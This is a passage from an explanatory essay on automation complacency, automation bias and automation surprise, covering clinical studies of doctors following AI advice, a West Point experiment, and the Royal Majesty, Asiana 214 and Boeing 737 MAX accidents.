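By this standard the warehouse supervisor did check too little, because reading the dial by the door would have taken almost no effort. If the effort of a check is set at 0.01 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is about 0.011%, so she should have read the dial nearly every time she walked past.

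In practice nobody knows *p*, so people have to estimate it from experience. If a system failed in 1.1% of uses, a user would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 270 uses without a failure. Someone who has had a few dozen uneventful uses therefore can't tell whether the failure rate is above or below the threshold. Wickens uses the term "black swan" for failures so rare that the user never expects to meet one. He gives the example of a 0.1% failure rate, at which the typical person never sees a failure. With a 90% catch rate, checking for such failures is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about 1,100 times the cost of a check. In aviation or medicine the loss can easily be that large, but users can't learn this from their own experience.

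When an aid becomes more reliable, people can miss a larger share of its errors even as fewer errors get through overall. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and its users miss half of its errors. In 100 cases, it makes ten errors and five get through. A better aid is right 99% of the time, but its users have become so relaxed that they miss 90% of its errors. In 100 cases, it makes one error, and on average 0.9 get through. That is less than a fifth as many as with the first aid, even though the second group of users is much more complacent.

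A high miss rate alone doesn't show that the better aid has made things worse. It would have done so only if the damage from each remaining error, or the number of cases people used the aid for, had grown by a factor of more than about five and a half. Either could happen, because a very reliable machine may fail mainly in strange situations where the stakes are high, and firms tend to give more work to machines that perform well.

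### When low checking is a fault

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki also argued that a missed failure in the experiments does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments will sometimes be looking at one when another fails, so even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would look at each instrument, and then show that the person looked less often than that.

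The 1993 experiment doesn't do this. It does show that people with the same three tasks could catch 82% of the failures, so 33% was not the limit. But perhaps the extra monitoring was not worth the effort, or people in the variable condition watched more than they needed to.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculates which has the lowest. Applied to existing data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but that their monitoring improved over time. The paper concludes that complacency does not fit this pattern, because learned carelessness should have made monitoring less efficient over time.

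They also found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the rule above that people should check less as failures become rarer. How much people should check depends on the model's assumptions about the task and on which downsides it includes. Anyone who accuses an operator of checking too little should therefore be able to state the assumptions behind the standard they are using.

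As Bainbridge noted, nobody can keep up constant attention, so it cannot be the standard. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), even elite military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses. If a job is safe only when someone watches a screen for eight hours without a break, the job's designer is at fault.

### Is complacency a folk model?

Some researchers would drop the concept altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that looks like a scientific explanation. They make three charges:

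- It swaps one label for another instead of breaking a large idea down into things that researchers can measure. An investigator explains that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, but the only evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the warning.
- Nothing can falsify it. If the crew misses the failure, they were complacent, and if they catch it, they weren't.
- People stretch it to cover situations that it was never meant to describe.

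They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

The word "complacency" in an accident report can also become an accusation against the people involved, though it may explain little about why they acted as they did.

Defenders of the similar concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust have replied that many experiments support these concepts. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. That reply does not automatically cover complacency, which needs an extra argument because its definition includes a standard.

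The better defence of complacency as a concept is that it can be falsified, since researchers have already found evidence against it in particular cases. On the three-part definition, someone who checks as often as they should and still misses a failure is not complacent. This was true of 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's experiment. The sampling model also gave a result that its developers thought inconsistent with complacency. But this defence works only where someone has stated how often a person should check and has recorded the checks. In many accident investigations nobody has done either, and the first two charges seem right in those cases.

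### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a good test of the concept because its officers did make regular checks. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed, and ignores sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver beeped briefly and showed a small "DR" on its display, and the autopilot kept steering by its estimates. About 34 hours after the cable failed, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

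The officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart throughout the voyage, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to show the ship on course. In terms of the rule above, *q* was close to zero, and plotting twice as often would have made no difference. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with a dead-reckoning estimate, but the two agreed because the receiver was now doing dead reckoning as well.

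The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from land-based radio signals. Comparing the two receivers would have revealed the problem, but the officers treated the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and as far as they knew, the GPS was working. If a comparison cost a dollar's worth of an officer's time and caught 90% of failures, it would have been worth making whenever the chance of an undetected fault was above about one in six million. By almost any reasonable standard, the officers checked the GPS against other sources too rarely, so all three parts of the definition apply.

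Complacency explains less of what happened on the last evening. The chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he checked an independent source, the radar. It showed a buoy at about the right time and place, which seemed to confirm what he already believed, but this was a different buoy, marking a wreck. Later the second officer failed to see the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He trusted the GPS over evidence that something was wrong, which is automation bias.

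The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its finding of probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the system's design and the procedures for using it. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is fair if an investigator stops at "overreliance", because that word groups together an uninformative position plot, an unused receiver, a misidentified buoy and a false report to the captain. Checking more often would have helped only if the officers had used a source independent of the GPS.

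## Automation bias when the adviser is an AI model

The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* gave the officers only a position, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient and add a page of reasons. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and concludes that it persists with new AI tools.

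Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support that conclusion, but their estimates of the effect's size differ a lot, partly because some compare wrong advice with right advice and others compare wrong advice with no advice. The first comparison usually gives a bigger number because it also includes the benefit of right advice.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

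In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

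These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case where the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did. The course did not prevent this loss but may have reduced it, which the study could not test because everyone who took part had been trained.

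The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) makes that comparison. In this study, 259 clinicians from nine US states made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. When shown wrong AI predictions, they were significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. They gave more unnecessary treatment and failed to treat more patients who needed it.

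In a third condition, the system withheld its wrong predictions. Clinicians then gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did when working alone, but they still failed more often to treat patients who needed it. Perhaps some of them took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as Skitka's students did with their aid. Only clinicians who were new to AI missed needed treatment more often than they did alone.

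A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes, points the same way. Correct AI support raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten", and incorrect support pushed accuracy below the level without AI. (A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less, so the figure presumably refers to the odds.)

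The largest effects come from an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Its 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and believed they came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

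| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these mammograms right. In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots tended to make more omission errors, but some of their experience was with reliable equipment. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has a firm opinion of her own to weigh against the AI's suggestion.

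Some of this bias may have little to do with automation. In a radiology study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A bad suggestion from a colleague can evidently mislead a doctor too. But an AI adviser changes how often doctors receive advice and how many of them receive the same mistake.

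### What good advice adds

Trials with planted errors measure how much harm an error does, but the advice in them is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead let the errors arise naturally. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources and could change their own answer.

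Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also let us separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

So wrong advice did make these physicians worse than they were on their own. It did this on only 92 decisions, though, and right advice helped on many more. The overall effect of an adviser is

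net change = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

where *e* is the share of questions the adviser gets wrong, *g* is the average gain in accuracy when it is right, and *h* is the average loss when it is wrong. For CORA, *e* was 12.5%, *g* was about 16.1 points and *h* about 18.5 points, which gives 14.1 − 2.3, or a gain of 11.8 points. If the physicians had behaved the same way with a worse adviser, it would have done more harm than good only once it was wrong on about 47% of questions. In the Pakistani trial the flawed advice was wrong on half the cases, so its average says little about whether doctors should use ChatGPT.

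(The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the adviser's errors tend to fall on the most dangerous cases, the break-even point is lower.)

The physicians gave up a right answer to follow CORA's wrong advice 17 times. They rejected its right advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, so they lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Like Skitka's students, they would have done well by always following the advice, which would have scored 87.5%.

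A randomized crossover trial in lung pathology had similar results on a larger scale. Pathologists read the same cases with and without an AI model, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 assisted readings. In 477 of them, a diagnosis that was wrong without AI became right with it. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its wrong prediction in 93 of those. These matches may overstate deference to the model, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only the other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

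Twelve is a small number, but there were few chances for it to happen. If 81 of the 120 diagnoses were wrong anyway, at most 39 were right to begin with, so the pathologists gave up at least 31% of the right diagnoses that the model contradicted. For the dermatologists the figure was 35%. In both studies bad advice did little damage overall mainly because the model was seldom wrong where the doctor was right. The doctors were not especially good at resisting it. (Some of the 12 may be ordinary variation, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice won't always reach the same diagnosis.)

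Doctors sometimes gain almost nothing from a good adviser. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for physicians with only conventional resources, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then combined the two assessments. This approach did better than conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026) it did not clearly beat the AI working alone. *AI Consilium* also reports that, in the wider literature, clinicians with language models do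 better on average on several diagnostic measures, but the size of the gain varies with the model, the study design and the type of case.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Military users face the same two risks, following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger, to match the cadets. The public group took the test in 2022, and the cadets took it in May 2025.

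Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

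Kahn and colleagues had three hypotheses. Cadets might show more automation bias than the public, because officers work under time pressure and may not understand AI's technical limits. They might instead show less, because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use it in combat. The third hypothesis was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public in either case.

The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed. Across all trials in these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for sex, age, AI background and practice scores predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. These results support the second hypothesis over the first. The third failed because measured aversion was nearly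 the same in both groups (44.4% and 45.1%).

The aversion figures probably don't mean much. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they appear to have included every easy trial with AI advice. The AI gave advice in about 45% of the public's 7,020 trials, and half of those, about 1,580, would have been easy. The analysis contains 1,592 trials, and the cadets' numbers match just as closely. If so, "aversion" includes people who had already chosen the right answer, learned that the AI agreed, and so kept it. Kahn and colleagues call the aversion measure a proxy that can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

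It is also not certain that the public's errors were a bias. In the practice rounds they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a recommendation. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but the cadets also changed their answers about half as often overall, so part of their advantage may be a general reluctance to switch.

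Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, which is better evidence of good judgement. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group responded very differently to the AI than to the human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' results, but concede that they cannot prove it. The results could also reflect how the academy selects its students, or ChatGPT's rise in popularity between the two surveys. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

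In the military, risk can come from the organization as well as from individual judgement. Kahn and colleagues fault the organization if its procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also think early reports that analysts using Lavender had only seconds to check a target were likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

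### Experts and crowd workers

Much of the research on AI advice does not study doctors or soldiers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Only 12 of the 41 papers in its overview tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

Nine studies in the review found automation bias and four did not. Ziadeh and Knoche sort them by who took part:

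- Five of the studies that found it recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks that were not part of their work.
- Three used experts on tasks from their own work, and found much weaker evidence of bias.
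- All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks from their own work.

(The first three groups add up to ten rather than nine, so one of the counts must be off.)

Ziadeh and Knoche attribute this to crowd workers having no incentive to review the advice properly. Their explanation fits the rule about when a check is worth making, because a crowd worker loses little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer and loses paid time by checking it, so following the AI makes sense. An error rate from such a study is therefore a poor guide to what a surgeon would do, though it may be a better guide to what happens in an office where staff must clear two hundred AI-drafted decisions a day and nobody looks at the errors.

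But the review can't show that expertise protects people. The crowd workers mostly made predictions, which are harder than the diagnostic tasks in many other studies, so the type of task varied along with the type of person. Counting studies for and against also ignores their size, and a small study of busy experts can easily miss a real effect.

The medical experiments are the main evidence on the other side. The Pakistani physicians, the American clinicians and the radiologists were all experts doing tasks close to their usual work, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy considerably. But their mistakes could not harm patients. Motivation may matter more than expertise, and if so, laboratory studies of doctors share some of the weakness of studies of crowd workers.

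Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used written cases or structured tasks. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients. Its analysts compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss a doctor who followed bad advice once in fifty consultations.

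### What differs from a cockpit

The students in Skitka's experiment could check the aid against gauges on the same screen that were always right. A doctor can check an AI's advice against the scan and the laboratory results, which are independent of the AI but need interpretation. A manager who asks a language model to summarize the law on an unfamiliar question may have nothing to check the answer against without doing the research.

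People sometimes use the model as a second opinion, but its opinion may not be independent of theirs. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave models 61 published case records, with or without a clinician's reasoning. The model and the clinician shared at least three possible diagnoses in 65.8% of simulations without that reasoning and in 93.5% with it. Good reasoning from the clinician made all 21 model versions more likely to include the right diagnosis, and misleading reasoning made 14 of them significantly less likely to include it.

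So a doctor who tells the model what she suspects and then takes its agreement as confirmation is in a similar position to the officers who plotted their course from the GPS receiver they were supposed to be checking. The experiment tested only the models, and nobody measured how often such agreement misleads a doctor.

Writers most often cite fluency as the difference between AI models and older automated advisers. When a person gives a clear, well-organized explanation, it is some evidence that they know the subject. A language model can write equally clear explanations for right and wrong answers, so clarity is much weaker evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asserts, but does not test, that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible than older automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the concern plausible but found no study that tested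 it directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose and compare how many accept each version.

Some indirect evidence comes from Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of research on AI explanations. It reports that physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians also deferred strongly when they saw the explanation before forming a judgement. The dermatologists in the CORA study had to answer first, so they may have resisted bad advice better than doctors who see the AI's answer straight away.

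Citations may give false reassurance in the same way. When the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, physicians who thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues warn that apparent support can lead doctors to abandon right answers. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have read the sources generously because they already found the answer convincing.

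An AI model's errors also don't follow a fixed pattern. The designers of a cockpit alert decide which events trigger it, so a trained pilot can know what it means when no alert sounds. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the other finding in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When asked for all significant findings, they mentioned it nearly every time. A doctor who makes a narrow request could therefore get a competent answer that omits the most urgent problem.

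Shin tested no doctors, so the claim that they would miss what the model left out remains an assumption. Unpredictable errors might even help in one respect, since people in the 1993 flight experiment monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. But they had the chance to notice that variation, which a reader can't do without being able to tell wrong answers from right ones.

Checking an AI model's advice can also take more effort than reading a gauge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites earlier research in which people deferred more as advice became harder to verify, which is what the rule for checking predicts.

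People do not always check an AI's suggestions, even when checking is easy. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The better-informed group accepted a higher rate of flawed suggestions and produced letters with more grammatical errors. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, so the effect of knowing how the system works is uncertain. Participants could have found each mistake by reading a single sentence carefully, but some mistakes still ended up in the letters.

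## Automation surprise: when the system does something its user did not expect

The people who wrote cover letters with a faulty AI assistant could read each suggestion before accepting it. A system that acts by itself doesn't give its user that chance, so the user may learn what it did only from the results. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* didn't discover until after the ship ran aground that their GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

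*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "automation surprise" for situations in which something the automation does, or fails to do, surprises the crew. It begins when the automation is set to do something different from what the crew believes it is set to do. Nobody notices the difference at first, but later the aircraft does something the crew doesn't expect, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, or climbing through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings also wrote a handbook chapter on the subject in 1997.

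In the incidents and simulator flights that Woods and Sarter studied, crews generally discovered the automation's unexpected actions from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that showed what the automation was doing. By then the error has begun to have effects, and there may be too little time to correct it. A crew that overshoots its altitude in an empty sky can usually descend again, but it may have only a few seconds to respond if it discovers a similar error 200 feet above the ground.

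### Modes and the conditions for surprise

Many of these cases involve modes, settings that change how a system behaves or how it interprets an input. Someone who types a password with caps lock on makes a mode error, because the same keystrokes would be right with it off. Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently depending on the mode, so they object to calling it simply human error.

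With caps lock, the user pressed the key that changed the mode, but an airliner's automation can also switch to a mode that nobody selected, depending on the pilots' earlier inputs, its internal logic and its sensor readings. These indirect mode changes explain some of the questions that pilots asked when they described incidents to researchers, such as "How did I get into this mode?"

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

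1. The system acts on its own, without an immediately preceding instruction from its user.
2. The user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works in different situations, has gaps.
3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

No single condition is enough to cause a surprise. A household thermostat turns on the heating without a command, but this doesn't surprise its owner, who knows the rule it follows. Woods and Sarter drew the list from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and interviews. These sources are good evidence that the three conditions often occur together in real surprises, but they don't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require an experiment that varied them separately.

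The third condition can hold even when the missing information is on a screen, as it often is. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from "observability", which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. Anyone who looked at the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver could see the small "DR", but the display failed this test.

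### A mode change on the approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a sea wall while landing at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident partly to an indirect mode change. A trainee captain was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing. The steps below combine the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* with an account by two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015).

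1. Air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and reached that point much too high.
2. To get down faster, the trainee selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. He had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb.
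3. He quickly disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Because he had moved the levers by hand in this mode, the autothrottle, which had been controlling the engines to keep the right speed, changed to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD it does not control speed. He believed that it would soon resume doing so.
5. The cockpit display announced the change for ten seconds, and none of the three pilots noticed.
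6. At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, exactly right for landing. But the engines were still at idle, and the speed was falling.
7. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the trainee at least 24. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Three of the 291 passengers died.

Step 2 resembles the caps-lock error because the same button starts a climb or a descent depending on the selected altitude. Step 4 is the indirect mode change. The trainee got the lower thrust he wanted, but he also switched off speed control without knowing it.

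At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, which would have brought it to the ground in 25 seconds. The detection times in step 7 used up most of that time, though they would hardly matter at cruising altitude. A glance at the airspeed at 500 feet would have been falsely reassuring, because it was right at that moment but wrong soon afterwards.

All three conditions were present here. The autothrottle changed modes as a side effect of an action with another purpose. The feedback was a short message on a display, shown while the pilots were busy with a steep approach. The aircraft also had a low-speed alert, but the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has more height and time.

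The trainee's mental model had serious gaps. He thought the autothrottle would always engage by itself to keep a minimum speed, but this feature does not work in HOLD. He also did not understand how the flight directors, which display steering guidance, affected the autothrottle. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and held 137 knots. The airline's informal practice was to switch both off and then turn the instructor's back on, but the crew followed it loosely, so at least one was always on. It is hard to blame a pilot for not guessing that these switches could determine whether anything was controlling his speed.

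Pilots may forget such exceptions even after being told about them. One ground instructor told the NTSB that he had warned a class, including this trainee, about the wake-up feature. Bramble also cites a 2012 study in which 60% of the pilots said they felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation only after flying the aircraft in service for about three months.

### Surprise without a fault, and faults without surprise

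The autothrottle on Flight 214 did not malfunction. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported from the NTSB's hearing that the trainee had told investigators he was "astonished" that it did not maintain speed. The ground instructor had seen the same behaviour three times and called it an "anomaly". Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, replied that the aircraft was working as designed. A government test pilot who flew the similar system on the Boeing 787 had not understood the feature either.

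An automation surprise can therefore happen without a malfunction, whenever the system does something other than what the user expects. The mistake may lie in the user's understanding, the manual or both. The warehouse trouble began with a stuck sensor, but here the equipment was working properly when it stopped doing something the pilots were counting on. Woods and Sarter list "performed as designed" among designers' usual responses to such events. That may be true, but an instructor and a test pilot didn't understand the design either, so the trainee's confusion doesn't explain much. The NTSB listed the system's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors.

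A failure can also occur without an automation surprise. If the crew knows before departure that the autothrottle is broken, they will control the thrust by hand and the automation won't surprise them. An engine fire that sets off a correct alarm may startle the crew, but it isn't an automation surprise, because the warning system did what they expected.

A mismatch that nobody discovers is harder to classify. It isn't strictly a surprise, because nobody noticed it, but the system's behavior still differed from what the user expected. Woods and Sarter report that coordination between crews and automation occasionally breaks down in normal operations, mostly without significant consequences. Some of these mismatches presumably end before anyone notices them, for instance because the pilot selects another mode for an unrelated reason. If researchers ask pilots how often automation surprises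 them, they will therefore count only the mismatches that pilots noticed. A watchful pilot could report more surprises than an inattentive one who experiences just as many mismatches.

People may also see that the aircraft is not doing what they expected but not know which system is responsible.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, both shortly after take-off. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

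Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines than the previous 737. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS to counter that tendency. The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps on the wings were fully retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

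Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. This makes sense if the angle really is too high, but a faulty sensor may show a high angle for the rest of the flight, however often the pilot corrects the trim (the setting of the stabilizer). MCAS would then push the nose down, stop when the pilot pressed the switch, and push again five seconds later.

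#### What the crews knew

The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the first crash and published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The committee's head, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. No light showed when MCAS was active, and the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing rejected the idea of one.

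Hollnagel and Dekker describe MCAS as software that neither the pilots nor the airlines knew about, which fits the first accident but not the second. In November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots which procedure to follow. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew" about MCAS and had gone over the procedure for disabling it.

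Even a pilot who knew the older 737 well had reason to expect that pulling back on the control column would stop the trim. On that aircraft, if the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back activates a switch under the floor that stops the trim motor. MCAS disables that switch because it is meant to trim the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so pulling back does not stop it. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error. A pilot who didn't know which system was moving the stabilizer could not predict what the aircraft would do, although the designer could predict it exactly.

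The crew of Flight 610 also triggered an indirect mode change when they retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off that armed MCAS. They later extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which stopped the automatic trimming, and then retracted them. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out.

#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing assessed how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, could counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and would follow memorized emergency procedures. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

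Boeing also had pilots test the failure in a simulator, but the test simulated only the stabilizer's movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and watched the nose drop. The test left out the sensor fault that would cause this in a real flight, and the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, those effects included alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, also activated around take-off.

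Boeing tested whether pilots could handle unwanted trim when it was the obvious problem, but the accident crews first had to identify the problem while a stall warning shook the captain's control column. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots' responses.

A different crew had faced the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, so there are three crews' responses to compare. The NTSB took its details from the preliminary accident reports.

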